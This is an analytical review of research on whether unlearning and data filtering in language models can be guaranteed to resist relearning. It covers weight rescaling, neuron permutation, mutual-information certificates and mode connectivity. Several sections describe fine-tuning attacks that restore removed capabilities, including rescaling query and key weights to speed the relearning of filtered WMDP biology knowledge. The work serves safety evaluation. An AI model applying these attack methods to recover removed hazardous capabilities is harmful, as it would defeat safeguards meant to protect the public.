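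A model with reordered neurons trains exactly like the original, because the inverse of a reordering matrix is its transpose, which makes $P$ the identity. Rescaling does affect training speed. If $A$ multiplies one block of weights by $\alpha$ and divides a matching block by $\alpha$, then $P$ divides the first block's gradient by $\alpha^2$ and multiplies the second's by $\alpha^2$. An attacker could get the same result by keeping the original weights and giving the two blocks different step sizes.

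*Symmetry Teleportation for Accelerated Optimization* (2022) had already used symmetries to speed up ordinary training. Its algorithm pauses gradient descent at scheduled points to move to the equivalent weights with the largest gradient. The move leaves the loss unchanged, but the next updates reduce it faster.

Rosati and colleagues draw the consequence for guarantees. Suppose the property $\gamma$ is the same for all equivalent weight settings and the certificate is supposed to cover all of them. The same number $B$ must then hold for each setting, including the fastest:

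$$B(\gamma(\theta)) \le \inf_{g}\, \tau^{\epsilon}(g \cdot \theta; \mathcal{A}),$$

where $g$ runs over the symmetries. This limits any certificate that depends only on the model's function, for example one based on test accuracy. It doesn't make certificates impossible, because the limit is still high if every equivalent setting is slow to train. If an attacker can reach only some of the equivalent settings, a robust certificate has to cover only those.

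A network with two weights shows how large the effect can be. Let the output be $a\,b\,x$ and the correct answer $x$, where $x$ is either 1 or $-1$. The developer has removed the capability by setting $a = 0$, and the attacker trains only $a$, with a step size of 0.01. The loss is $\tfrac12(ab - 1)^2$ and its slope with respect to $a$ is $b(ab - 1)$, so one update changes the error $1 - ab$ to

$$(1 - 0.01\,b^2)(1 - ab).$$

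| $b$ | Factor per update | Updates until the error is below 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 230 |
| 3 | 0.91 | 25 |
| 10 | 0 | 1 |

All three networks output zero for every input, and each is a rescaled copy of the others. A certificate based only on their outputs can't guarantee that an attack will need more than one update. Too much rescaling hurts the attacker, because each update increases the error once $b$ exceeds about 14.1.

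A larger step size has the same effect as a larger $b$. With $b = 1$, a step size of 0.09 also takes 25 updates and a step size of 1 takes one. Only the product of the step size and $b^2$ matters, so an attacker who tunes the step size gains nothing from rescaling this network. In a large model with one shared step size, rescaling can speed up some weights while slowing others, which tuning the step size can't do.

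A guarantee weakens as it covers more attacks. In the same network at $b = 1$, an attack with step size 0.01 on the weights as released takes exactly 230 updates. If the attacker may also rescale $b$ to as much as 3, the guarantee falls to 25 updates, and if the attacker may choose any step size, it falls to one.

### Removing all the information

Information seems a better basis for a guarantee than test accuracy. Deeb and Roger defined removal by mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another:

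$$I(Y; Z) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid Z).$$

Here $H(Y)$ is the uncertainty about $Y$, equal to one bit for a fair coin flip, and $H(Y \mid Z)$ is the uncertainty that remains once $Z$ is known. Mutual information is zero only when $Y$ and $Z$ are independent. In that case, no decoding method can use $Z$ to guess $Y$ better than it could from how common each value of $Y$ is.

This standard is demanding, but an invertible change of the weights leaves the information in them unchanged, so every rescaled copy of a model has the same mutual information. The limit set by the fastest copy therefore applies here too.

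Rosati and colleagues treat filtering and capability removal separately. For filtering, they ask how much the trained weights reveal about a randomly drawn set of harmful examples. The answer is zero if the developer filters out the whole set and it is independent of everything else used in training. The model can still learn the same skill from other data. For capability removal, they ask how much a model's internal representation reveals about the correct answers.

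The two-weight network can have zero information in both senses and still relearn in a single update. If $b = 1$, $a = 0$ and the output is treated as the representation, the representation is zero for every input and so contains no information about the answer. One update with step size 1 moves $a$ to 1 and the loss to zero. If $a$ had started at zero and training on harmless data had changed only other weights, the information about the harmful examples would also be zero. A certificate based on either quantity therefore can't guarantee that relearning takes more than one update for any class that includes this model and this attack.

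As in the two-neuron network, setting both weights to zero stops gradient descent. A model that retains no information about a capability could therefore relearn it in one update or never relearn it.

This counterexample disproves a universal rule, but it is weak evidence about ordinary language models because the input already contains the answer and the attacker has to correct only one number. A certificate for a narrower class of models could exclude such cases if the developer could show that a real model belonged to the class.

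The same thing can happen in a larger model, though. Suppose a model's final layer multiplies a list of features by a matrix and adds a constant. Setting the matrix to zero removes all information from the layer's output. But the features remain, and the output responds to a change in any of the layer's weights exactly as it did before.

Rosati and colleagues built such a case with Pythia-160M, a small public language model. They froze the model and trained a classifier on top of it to sort news articles into four topics. They then set one of the classifier's layers to zero, which erased all information about the topic from that layer's output, and retrained only that layer. The classifier reached 70% accuracy after a median of one update.

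Multiplying the weights just before the erased layer by 0.125 increased the recovery time to 11 updates, and multiplying them by 0.02 increased it to 306. At 0.015, all five runs failed to reach the target within 500 updates. The outputs at release were identical in every case, however, and a suitably larger step size exactly restores the original speed. The original fast recovery isn't surprising, because the layers on either side of the erased one had already learned the task. Still, testing only the erased layer's output would have indicated perfect removal.

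Training order can separate information from relearning time in the opposite way. For example, suppose a model's output is a single weight $\theta$, which starts at zero. The model trains with step size 0.5 on one harmful example, whose label $Y$ is 1 or $-1$ with equal probability, and ten safe examples labeled 0.

If the harmful example comes last, the final weight is $0.5\,Y$. If it comes first, each safe example halves its effect and leaves about $0.0005\,Y$. The weight has the same sign as $Y$ in both cases, so it contains the full bit. Fine-tuning with step size 0.1 brings the loss below 0.01 after 12 updates when the harmful example came last, and after 19 when it came first. A model never trained on the harmful example also takes 19 updates, although it contains no information about it.

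The difference in time comes entirely from the starting loss, because the landscape has the same curvature in each case. The example assumes exact arithmetic. With enough rounding or noise, a remnant as small as $0.0005\,Y$ could disappear.

To test whether order matters in language models, Rosati and colleagues placed a fixed amount of target training at different points within Pythia-160M's training on general text. Relearning tended to be faster when the target training came later. The relearning time fell sharply near the end of training for news classification, and less for text generation. They didn't measure mutual information in these runs, so the evidence that it can stay equal while relearning time changes comes from the one-weight model.

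### Rescaling the filtered and unfiltered models

The most important experiment uses two of the 6.9-billion-weight models that O'Brien and colleagues trained, one on unfiltered data and the other on data that had gone through the strong filter. Rosati and colleagues multiplied the query weights in every attention head by a factor $\alpha$ and divided the key weights by the same factor. This requires no data or training and changes the outputs by no more than rounding error.

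They fine-tuned all of each model's weights on 1,173 WMDP biology questions and kept 100 others for testing. The attack made one pass through the questions, which took 293 updates of plain gradient descent on small batches, at a step size of 0.00025. They checked accuracy every 25 updates. Each row of the table gives the median number of updates and the mean accuracy from three runs, which differed only in the order of the questions.

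| Model | $\alpha$ | Updates to 60% on training questions | Final accuracy, training questions | Final accuracy, held-out questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 1 | 125 | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Unfiltered | 1/24 | 225 | 61.5% | 42.7% |
| Filtered | 1 | 150 | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered | 8 | 125 | 69.3% | 54.0% |

Rescaling brought the filtered model's accuracy on the training questions to 69.3%, about the same as the unfiltered model's 68.9%. On held-out questions, it narrowed the gap between the two models from 14.7 points to 6.0. The held-out result is better evidence of knowledge, since a model can improve on training questions by memorising them. But with 100 test questions, an accuracy can shift by about five points depending on which questions happen to be chosen, so it is hard to tell how much of a gap remains.

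Rosati and colleagues conclude that the earlier tamper-resistance results are "simply artifacts of the parameterization chosen to represent the model". But if a guarantee must hold at the fastest equivalent setting, their own theory requires a different comparison, between the filtered and unfiltered models, each at its fastest scaling.

The experiments covered only the four combinations in the table. They sped up the filtered model and slowed down the unfiltered one, but did not try to speed up the unfiltered one. If a factor of 8 helped the unfiltered model as much as it helped the filtered one, the original gap would return in full. Slowing the unfiltered model shows that a ranking under one fixed attack can reverse, but an attacker has no reason to slow the model down.

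A search for the fastest setting would also have to consider a separate factor for every attention head, not just one for the whole model. Zhao and colleagues also describe a symmetry of standard attention that allows the factor to be any invertible matrix instead of a number.

All four conditions used a step size of 0.00025. Under plain gradient descent, a factor of 8 is equivalent to making the step size 64 times larger for the key weights and 64 times smaller for the query weights. The gain may therefore have occurred because 0.00025 was a poor choice for the filtered model, in which case ordinary tuning might have achieved as much.

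In their earlier comparison of ten defences, Rosati and colleagues attacked the same filtered model with AdamW, a common optimiser for language models. Tripling the learning rate in that attack made far more difference than rescaling did here. Glarou and Jaggi avoided the problem by giving the attacker the learning rate and schedule that worked fastest on each model.

The slowed model is also hard to interpret. A factor of 1/24 makes the effective step 576 times larger for the query weights and 576 times smaller for the key weights. The model could have progressed slowly because the steps were too large for part of the network, as happens in the two-weight example when $b$ is too big.

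The experiment also uses a different attack from the one behind the original claim. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned on biology documents for about 10,000 updates, while Rosati and colleagues used 293 updates on questions from the test itself. Even without rescaling, the filtered model passed 60% on the training questions after 150 updates, so filtering already gave little protection in this setting. A run this short also can't show whether the remaining difference on held-out questions would close with more training.

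Part of the improvement may come from hints in the answer choices rather than biology knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues found that the unfiltered model scored 73.3% on questions that other models could answer from the choices alone, but 43.2% on the rest. Rosati and colleagues used the full set of questions, so fine-tuning could have taught the models to exploit these hints.

General familiarity with multiple-choice questions is a less likely explanation. O'Brien and colleagues trained an unfiltered model and a more lightly filtered one on nearly 99,000 questions from other fields, and each model's accuracy on the harder biology questions rose by only about two points.

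The result still matters for comparing models by relearning time. A change that takes little compute and preserves the outputs moved the filtered model's held-out accuracy by 8.7 points and the unfiltered model's by 17.3. A gap measured under one fixed attack therefore can't be attributed entirely to the information that filtering removed. Rosati and colleagues say this more carefully elsewhere in the paper, limiting their conclusion to these runs and this training budget. It remains open whether filtering still slows an attacker who tunes the attack for each model.

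### Rescaling a model after unlearning

A smaller experiment tests the same idea on a capability that a model learned and then lost. Rosati and colleagues taught BERT-Tiny, a language model with two main layers, to sort news articles into four topics. They then removed its ability to distinguish world news from business news, while keeping its ability to classify sports and science, by pushing its activations on the unwanted topics towards its activations on randomly chosen articles from the other two.

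Accuracy on the removed topics fell from 91.7% to 53.4%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, and accuracy on the retained topics was 96.3%. A simple decoder extracted less information about the removed topics from the final layer than from the same layer of a randomly initialised network. A stronger decoder might have found more, so this result doesn't prove that the information was gone.

Relearning counted as complete when accuracy on the removed topics reached 75% and the loss fell to 0.5. The researchers tried three step sizes for each model and reported the fastest result.

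| Model | Updates to relearn |
|---|---|
| After removal, average of three runs | 252 |
| After removal, one of those runs | 280 |
| The same run, rescaled by a factor of 32 | 25 |
| Pretrained model never taught the news topics | 75 |
| Randomly initialised model | More than 1,000 |

The two models had the same outputs and internal activations at release, and the attacks used the same batches of examples, so the difference between 280 and 25 updates can't come from information that removal left in only one of them. Since the researchers rescaled only one run, the size of the speed-up in other runs is unknown.

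Both versions relearned fastest at the largest of the three step sizes. An even larger step size might have narrowed the gap by helping the unscaled model more, so this comparison doesn't fully separate the effect of rescaling from that of step-size tuning either.

The evidence is mixed on whether unlearning merely hides a capability. At its original scale, the edited model needed more than three times as many updates to learn the news topics as the control, a pretrained model that had never learned them, so the removal apparently made the task harder to learn. After rescaling, the edited model was three times faster than the control. But the researchers didn't rescale the control, so its fastest time is unknown. The control was also much less useful at release, with 34.1% accuracy on the retained topics.

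Rosati and colleagues also measured how strongly the model's outputs on the removed topics responded to small changes in the weights. Rescaling roughly doubled this overall sensitivity but made relearning 11 times faster. A developer who had measured this sensitivity at release would have seriously underestimated the speed-up.

Rescaling also affects how fast a model learns new information, as opposed to relearning removed knowledge. In another test, Pythia-14M, a smaller relative of Pythia-160M, learned 128 random pairings of items and words. It needed between 865 and 1,825 updates, depending on which of six query-key scalings it had.

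### Other optimisers

The main rescaling experiments use plain gradient descent, but people usually fine-tune language models with Adam or its variant AdamW. The formula for $P$ doesn't apply to these optimizers, because they divide each gradient by a running estimate of its size.

Kim (2026), in *Same Function, Different Trajectory*, works out how rescaling affects training with Adam. Suppose rescaling makes the query weights $c$ times larger and the key weights $c$ times smaller. The gradient of the query weights becomes $c$ times smaller, but Adam cancels this change and moves the weights by the same amount as before. Since the query weights are now larger, their relative change is $c$ times smaller. The relative change in the key weights is $c$ times larger. Under plain gradient descent, both factors would be $c^2$, so Adam weakens the dependence on scale but doesn't remove it.

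Kim proves that two equivalent models trained with the same step size do not stay equivalent under any standard optimiser, including gradient descent, AdamW and Lion. The difference can be large in practice. When Kim rescaled a saved language model with 123.8 million weights and resumed training, its loss at the restart barely changed, but its final perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, was 3.78 points higher than the original's.

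Here rescaling made training worse, so an attacker can't assume that any large factor will help and has to search for a good one. The relearning time counts only the updates in the successful run and excludes that search and any failed runs with poor step sizes.

Kim's remedy could make comparisons between models fairer. It rescales each matching pair of weight matrices until the two have the same overall size, which gives all the rescaled copies one standard setting. If a tester did this to every model and started the optimiser afresh, copies that differed only in such scaling would train identically. This would remove an accidental difference between models, but it wouldn't provide a certificate, because the standard setting may not be the one that trains fastest.

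### What could still be guaranteed

Rosati and colleagues present their result as a limit on what can be certified from information alone. They think filtering and unlearning can still slow an attack, for example by raising the starting loss or changing how the network responds to updates. But guaranteeing a slowdown would require showing that these effects persist throughout the attack.

They prove one bound on relearning time themselves, an upper bound. Under certain conditions on how strongly the outputs respond to the weights, an attack must succeed within a calculable number of updates. In the two-weight example with $b = 1$ and a step size of 0.01, their formula gives 459 updates, and the attack takes 230. A developer needs a lower bound, a number of updates before which no permitted attack can succeed.

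Distance gives a simple lower bound on the number of updates an attack needs. If no update can move the weights by more than $r$, and the nearest weights with the capability are a distance $D$ away, the attack takes at least $D/r$ updates. In the same example, $a$ has to move 0.9 and no update moves it more than 0.01, so the attack takes at least 90 updates. This is a true certificate, but it depends on a limit on step length that an attacker can ignore. Rescaling also changes both distances, and at $b = 3$ the bound falls to 10. For a large network, finding the nearest weights with the capability would also be very hard.

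Some optimisers avoid the problem of scale. Natural gradient descent measures each step by how much it changes the model's predictions, so in its ideal form it behaves the same way in every equivalent setting of the weights. Rosati and colleagues leave open whether anyone can prove useful certificates against attacks that use such optimisers. They also leave open how certificates would work once training changes the model's internal features, since a measurement made at release may then no longer describe the model under attack.

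The value of a guarantee against a stated attack depends on who might undo the removal. In their earlier paper, Rosati and colleagues distinguish deliberate attackers from people who fine-tune a model for ordinary purposes and might restore a capability by accident. The guarantee is worth little against an attacker who can use a different attack, which is a fair objection to this view. But most people who fine-tune for ordinary purposes will use standard optimisers and settings, so a guarantee that covers those would protect against a real risk.

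To cover deliberate attackers, the stated family of attacks would have to include different optimisers, step sizes, data and rescalings, with a limit on total resources. Rosati and colleagues exclude attackers with enough resources to train a model from scratch, because no change to the released weights could stop them.

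## Does the interchangeability of neurons add ways back?

Rescaling can change how fast a model relearns, but the enormous number of copies counted in step 1 of the argument for reversibility comes from reordering neurons. Whether those extra copies speed up relearning depends on how a reordered network trains.

### Training a reordered network

Let $\Pi$ be the matrix that reorders the full list of weights, keeping each neuron's incoming and outgoing weights together. It has a single 1 in each row and column and zeros elsewhere, so its transpose undoes it. A matrix with this property is orthogonal. By the general result of Rosati and colleagues for linear symmetries, the gradient of the reordered network is then the original gradient in a new order:

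$$\nabla L(\Pi\theta) = \Pi\,\nabla L(\theta).$$

If gradient descent takes the original network through $\theta_0, \theta_1, \theta_2, \dots$, it takes the reordered one through $\Pi\theta_0, \Pi\theta_1, \Pi\theta_2, \dots$, and the two have the same outputs after every update.

That result covers only plain gradient descent, but for reordering it is easy to extend to other optimisers. Momentum replaces the gradient with a running sum of past gradients:

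$$m_{t+1} = \beta m_t + \nabla L(\theta_t), \qquad \theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\, m_{t+1}.$$

Both runs start with $m_0 = 0$. If the reordered run has the sum $\Pi m_t$ before an update, it has $\beta\,\Pi m_t + \Pi\nabla L(\theta_t) = \Pi m_{t+1}$ afterwards, so the two runs stay matched.

Adam keeps running averages of the gradient $g_t$ and of its square. Leaving out a correction that depends only on the number of updates, it computes

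$$m_{t+1} = \beta_1 m_t + (1-\beta_1)\,g_t, \qquad v_{t+1} = \beta_2 v_t + (1-\beta_2)\,g_t^2, \qquad \theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\,\frac{m_{t+1}}{\sqrt{v_{t+1}} + \epsilon}.$$

The squaring, square root and division act on each weight separately, so reordering the neurons before or after these steps gives the same result. The same is true of AdamW, Lion and any other optimiser that applies the same rule to every neuron in a layer.

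Orthogonality alone is not enough for Adam. A 45-degree rotation is also orthogonal, and it turns the gradient $(1, 0)$ into about $(0.71, 0.71)$. Adam's first update would move one weight by $\eta$ in the original network but two weights by $\eta$ in the rotated one, a step 1.41 times as long. Reordering the weights avoids this because it moves the gradient's entries without mixing them.

Relearning therefore takes exactly as long from every reordered copy of an unlearned model $\theta_u$:

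$$\tau^{\epsilon}(\Pi\theta_u; \mathcal{A}) = \tau^{\epsilon}(\theta_u; \mathcal{A}).$$

This assumes that both attacks use the same examples in the same order and start the optimiser afresh. If the attack trains only some neurons, it has to train the same ones in their new positions. Rounding errors can make the runs differ slightly, without giving either an advantage.

### Why the number of copies doesn't help

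This result concerns where relearning starts, not where it could end, which is the subject of step 1. Someone might object that more copies of the original model still give training more possible endpoints.

Suppose an attacker sorts the neurons in every layer after each update, for example by their first incoming weight, and reorders the optimiser's running averages to match. Sorting doesn't change the model's outputs, and later updates are the same except for the order of the neurons, so the attack succeeds after the same number of updates as it would without sorting. But apart from ties, only one ordering of the original model is sorted, so the attacker can reach only that copy. For a network with three layers of 512 neurons, relearning therefore takes as many updates with one copy available as with all $10^{3498}$.

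The copies could still shorten the straight-line distance from the unlearned model to the nearest setting with the capability, but only if a reordered copy is closer than the original. By the triangle inequality, no copy is closer if unlearning moved the weights less than half the distance from the original to its nearest reordered copy. Swapping two neurons moves a network by $\sqrt{2}$ times the distance between their weights, so a copy can be closer only if some neurons were already very similar or unlearning moved the weights a long way. Swapping very similar neurons shortens the distance only slightly. After a long move, a closer copy might exist, but the sorting argument still applies.

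An attacker also gains nothing by reordering neurons before training. Unlike rescaled copies, reordered copies all train equally fast, so a guarantee that holds for one holds for all of them. For neuron order, step 1 is true but doesn't support the conclusion that relearning takes little compute.

### Distance and barriers without matching

Reordering does affect the measurements that researchers use to compare models, as the two-neuron network shows after the edit that set $a_2$ to zero. The table gives distances and barriers relative to the original network, with the barrier measured on the retained example $(2, 4)$.

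| Network | $w_1$ | $a_1$ | $w_2$ | $a_2$ | Distance | Barrier | Updates to relearn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edited | 1 | 2 | −1 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 7 |
| Edited, then swapped | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3.61 | 8 | 7 |

Swapping the neurons creates a large barrier, as it did before the edit, but makes no difference to relearning.

The effect on distance is much greater in a large network. For any reordering,

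$$\lVert \Pi\theta - \theta \rVert^2 = 2\lVert\theta\rVert^2 - 2\,\theta \cdot \Pi\theta .$$

If the weights average about zero and the neurons are unrelated, a random shuffle makes the last term small, and the distance is about $1.41\lVert\theta\rVert$. Setting every weight to zero would move the network by only $\lVert\theta\rVert$, so a shuffle can move it further than that without changing its behaviour.

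Distances and barriers between two networks are meaningful only after matching, which means reordering the neurons to make the networks as similar as possible. For the swapped network above, the squared distance is 13 if the neurons stay in place and 9 if they are swapped back. Matching therefore swaps them back, which returns the distance to 3 and the barrier to zero.

This problem probably does little harm to comparisons between an original model and one obtained from it by further training. Each neuron starts in its old position and would have to change gradually into another neuron to trade places with it. Even the noise in Weight Distortion shouldn't confuse a matching method. For a neuron with 4,608 incoming weights, noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 has a length of about $0.02 \times \sqrt{4608} \approx 1.36$. If $u_i$ and $u_j$ are the incoming weights of two neurons and $\varepsilon$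 is the noise, then

$$\lVert u_i + \varepsilon - u_j \rVert^2 \approx \lVert u_i - u_j \rVert^2 + \lVert \varepsilon \rVert^2 ,$$

because independent noise is almost at right angles to any fixed direction in so many dimensions. The noisy neuron is still closer to its own old weights than to any other neuron's. The later repair could change this, but the distances that Siddiqui and colleagues measured are unlikely to come from neurons changing places.

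Experiments on further training support this. In *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation*, Sharma, Kwok and colleagues (2024) trained pairs of image classifiers that shared the first part of their training and then saw the data in different orders. When the runs separated after about five epochs, the finished networks had no error barrier between them on average, even without matching their neurons. Unlearning starts much later, from a finished model.

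*LLM Unlearning Reveals a Stronger-Than-Expected Coreset Effect in Current Benchmarks* (2025) gives similar evidence from language models. It compared a model unlearned on a full forget set with one unlearned on only 5% or 10% of it, and found that the unlearning score stayed almost constant along the straight line between their weights. However, using the smaller set may leave a model less resistant to relearning, according to the paper. Two models can thus be linearly connected, with their neurons in the same order, and still differ in how well a removal lasts.

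Differences in neuron order are more likely to mislead comparisons with a model retrained from scratch. Siddiqui and colleagues found a high barrier between their original and retrained models, although both had started from the same random weights. Sharma and colleagues note that, except in small networks, a shared starting point does not ensure linear connectivity. The two runs may have developed similar neurons in different positions, and if so, matching those neurons would lower the barrier. A high barrier before matching is therefore not a reliable sign that a capability is gone.

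The same caution applies to *Rethinking Federated Unlearning via the Lens of Memorization* (2026), a paper on models trained across many separate devices. The loss rises sharply and then gradually falls along the straight line from the original model to a retrained one. The paper concludes that the two models lie in different low-loss regions, but a difference in neuron order could produce the same curve.

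### How well matching works

In a network with several layers, reordering one layer also affects the next. If $P_i$ reorders layer $i$, the weight matrix $W_i$ and the constants $b_i$ that the layer adds become

$$W_i' = P_i W_i P_{i-1}^{\top}, \qquad b_i' = P_i b_i .$$

The first factor puts the layer's neurons in their new order, and the last adjusts for the new order of the layer below. Weight matching looks for the reorderings that bring two networks' weights closest together. Activation matching pairs neurons that respond similarly to the training data. Finding the best weight matching is NP-hard, so researchers use approximate methods. If such a method leaves a barrier, a better reordering may still exist.

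Interest in matching grew out of a conjecture in *The Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks* (Entezari et al., 2021) that sufficiently wide networks trained separately on the same data have no barrier between them once their neurons are suitably ordered. According to Sharma and colleagues, the paper's theorem covers only pairs of wide two-layer networks with random, untrained weights. The evidence from trained networks was indirect. Barriers between shuffled copies of one network resembled those between separately trained networks, as they would if separate runs found roughly the same solution with the neurons in a different order.

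In *Git Re-Basin*, Ainsworth and colleagues found reorderings for trained image classifiers that almost eliminated the barrier. This depended on wide networks and on layer normalisation, which standardises a layer's activations for each input. In *Rethinking Model Re-Basin and Linear Mode Connectivity*, Qu and Horvath (2024) say the necessary width is often impractical.

Sharma and colleagues then separated two claims that earlier papers tended to merge. The weak claim is that for any two networks, some reordering of one network's neurons makes it linearly connected to the other, though a third network may require a different reordering. The strong claim is that each network has one ordering that works with all the others at once.

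The weak claim has good support for wide networks. For two separately trained copies of VGG-16, an image classifier, one reordering of the neurons reduced the error barrier from around 70% to between 3% and 8%. Sharma and colleagues calculated the reordering at the end of training, but it worked about equally well at every earlier stage.

They tested the strong claim by matching networks A and B separately to a third network, C, and then measuring the loss barrier between A and B. The barrier fell as the networks became wider, but it stayed much higher than when they matched A directly to B. Comparing one unlearned model with one retrained model requires only the weak claim. The strong claim would imply that all solutions of a given kind form a single region once their neurons are matched.

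Finding a suitable reordering also depends on the matching method. Weight matching failed on networks trained for fewer than about 80 epochs, even though suitable reorderings existed. It relies on large weights, which appear late in training. Activation matching was generally more reliable, so it may be the safer choice for a model after unlearning has disturbed its weights.

Even well-matched networks can average badly. Suppose two paired neurons have activations with the same standard deviation $\sigma$ and correlation $r$. The average of their activations has standard deviation

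$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{1+r}{2}},$$

which is $0.87\sigma$ when $r = 0.5$. Shrinkage of this kind builds up from layer to layer, until the output barely depends on the input. In the fifth convolutional layer of two VGG-16 networks, Qu and Horvath measured average standard deviations of 42.8 and 48.9. Halfway between the matched networks, the figure was 8.9.

A correction called REPAIR restores the average and spread of each neuron's activations to values midway between those of the two networks. Qu and Horvath compared it with a version that restores only the spread. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10, where guessing would give 10%, for the network halfway between two matched networks.

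| Network | No correction | REPAIR | Spread only |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 14.2% | 75.1% | 84.3% |
| ResNet-20 without normalisation | 61.4% | 72.2% | 72.0% |
| ResNet-20 with Fixup initialisation | 42.8% | 73.3% | 71.4% |

Without a correction, this shrinkage causes most of VGG-16's barrier. The correction can be built into the network's weights and constants, but the resulting network no longer lies on the straight line between the other two. A low barrier after correction is therefore evidence of a low-loss path, though not necessarily a straight one.

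Language models are transformers, which have more symmetries than plain layered networks. Reordering the attention heads within a layer, or the units in its feed-forward part, leaves the model's output unchanged. But the layers all read from and write to a shared list of numbers, so any reordering of that list must be the same in every layer. Standard attention also allows the matrix changes that Zhao and colleagues describe for the query and key weights. Two transformers that differ only by such a change can still look far apart after perfect neuron matching.

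Studies of unlearned language models can often avoid this problem because they compare models descended from the same pretrained model. *Understanding Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Mode Connectivity* examined straight lines between unlearned and retrained models on TOFU. Measures of forgetting changed smoothly along the line only for NPO. Retraining on TOFU normally means fine-tuning the same pretrained model on the retained authors alone, so neuron order probably doesn't explain the difference between methods. It is also unclear whether a smooth path to a retrained model slows relearning. In the comparison of ten defences, the NPO model took slightly fewer updates to restore than the GradDiff model.

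### When the retrained model is in the same region

The original and retrained models saw nearly the same data, so if the conjecture is right, matching should often place them in the same low-loss region. That region would then contain one model with the capability and one that never had it, so finding an unlearned model there would not show which of the two it resembled.

The difficulty arises because the forget set contributes so little to the overall loss. If it makes up a fraction $p$ of the data, then

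$$L = (1-p)\,L_r + p\,L_f ,$$

where $L_r$ and $L_f$ are the average losses on the retain and forget sets. In the main experiments of Siddiqui and colleagues, $p$ was 0.01. A model that got every forgotten image wrong and every retained image right would have an overall error of one percentage point, which is below the two-point threshold that Frankle and colleagues used for a barrier. The error barrier that remained between the matched VGG-16 networks was three to eight points, so it could easily have hidden the complete loss of a forget set of that size.

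Measuring the barrier on the forget set alone doesn't solve this. On the straight line from the original two-neuron network to the one with $a_2 = 0$, the loss on the forget example is $4.5\lambda^2$, and the weighted average of the endpoint losses is $4.5\lambda$. The loss never rises above the average, so the barrier is zero even though the edited network has completely lost the behaviour.

Comparing an unlearned model with a retrained one is more informative, because both should do badly on the forget set. *Understanding Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Mode Connectivity* defines a barrier on the forget set as a fall in loss along the path. A large fall would mean that mixing two models without the behaviour had produced one with it. This would suggest at least one of them still contained something useful for it, but would not show how many updates relearning would take.

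In *Leveraging Per-Instance Privacy for Machine Unlearning*, Sepahvand, Thudi and colleagues (2025) measured barriers after matching. They ranked CIFAR-10 images by privacy loss, an upper bound on how much including one image can change the distribution of trained models. They estimated each image's privacy loss from the size of its gradient at 35 points during training. They then formed five forget sets of 1,000 images each, from low to high privacy loss, and unlearned each set by fine-tuning a ResNet-18 on the retain set for 25 epochs.

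Sepahvand and colleagues used the barrier between two models retrained from scratch as their baseline. This is sensible because imperfect matching should affect both the baseline and the barriers being tested. Before unlearning, barriers between the original and retrained models were larger for forget sets with higher privacy loss. After fine-tuning, the barriers fell to about the baseline. They regard a barrier that differs from the baseline as a sign that unlearning has failed.

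They also measured accuracy on the forget sets directly. Sets with higher privacy loss took more epochs to come within 5% of the retrained model's accuracy. This agrees with their theory for removing a single example by noisy gradient descent, in which the number of updates guaranteed to be enough grows roughly with the logarithm of the privacy loss. The available bounds for groups of examples were too loose to distinguish the five sets.

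The barrier result is harder to apply to forgetting. Sepahvand and colleagues define the barrier for any dataset but don't specify which data they used for this comparison, so it doesn't establish that forget-set loss behaves like that of a retrained model all along the path. If they used the whole training set, the forgotten images made up only 2% of it. They could still have a visible effect, because the loss penalises confident mistakes heavily. For example, an average loss of 5 on 2% of the images adds 0.1 to the average over the whole set.

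The barrier check is also weakest for ordinary images. If a retrained model can label an image correctly without having seen it, removing that image may hardly change the barrier. Tests based on outputs have a similar weakness. *On the Limits of Observability for Evaluating Coverage in Machine Unlearning* (2026) finds that an evaluator who compares a model's responses to fixed queries before and after a deletion can miss the deletion even when the developer retrained the model from scratch.

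Sepahvand and colleagues did not try to make their models relearn the forgotten images. They judged fine-tuning successful, but Siddiqui and colleagues found that it failed without a weight penalty. These results may not conflict, because the two groups used different forget sets and Sepahvand's group tuned the step size specifically for unlearning. But until someone runs relearning attacks on models that have passed the barrier check, passing it is weak evidence that a removal will last.

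## Do connected low-loss regions lead back to the removed behaviour?

A curved path of low loss usually connects two models, even when the straight line between them crosses a high loss barrier. Step 2 of the argument for reversibility relies on these paths. If every good solution is connected to every other, it might seem that further training could turn an unlearned model back into one with the capability.

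### How researchers found the paths

Two groups found such paths independently in 2018. In *Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs*, Garipov, Izmailov and colleagues trained two image classifiers from different random weights and fixed the results, $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$, as the ends of a curve. A third set of weights, $\theta_M$, controls how the curve bends:

$$\phi(t) = (1-t)^2\,\theta_A + 2t(1-t)\,\theta_M + t^2\,\theta_B, \qquad 0 \le t \le 1.$$

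Halfway along, the network is $\tfrac14\theta_A + \tfrac12\theta_M + \tfrac14\theta_B$, so the curve bends towards $\theta_M$ without reaching it. To train $\theta_M$, they repeatedly drew a random $t$, measured the loss of the network $\phi(t)$ on some training examples, and adjusted $\theta_M$ to reduce it. This lowers the average loss along the curve,

$$\int_0^1 L(\phi(t))\,dt,$$

while the two ends stay where they are.

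On the straight line between two VGG-16 networks, test error on CIFAR-10 reached 90%, the same as random guessing. Loss and error stayed nearly constant along the trained curves, and paths made of two straight segments joined at a trained bend also worked. There are many such paths. When Garipov and colleagues searched twice between the same two VGG-16 networks, which were 50 apart in weight space, the two bends were 29.6 apart. Combining the predictions of the network at one end of a curve with those of a network partway along it gave fewer errors than the end network alone, so the networks along a curve aren't just rescaled copies of its ends.

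Draxler, Veschgini and colleagues (2018), in *Essentially No Barriers in Neural Network Energy Landscape*, adapted a method that chemists use to find how molecules change shape. They placed a chain of networks between two trained ones and reduced the loss of each, moving it only at right angles to the chain so that it couldn't slide towards the ends. Where the loss between neighbours was still high, they added more networks. For ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, the highest test error along a path averaged 8.9%, compared with 8.5% at the ends.

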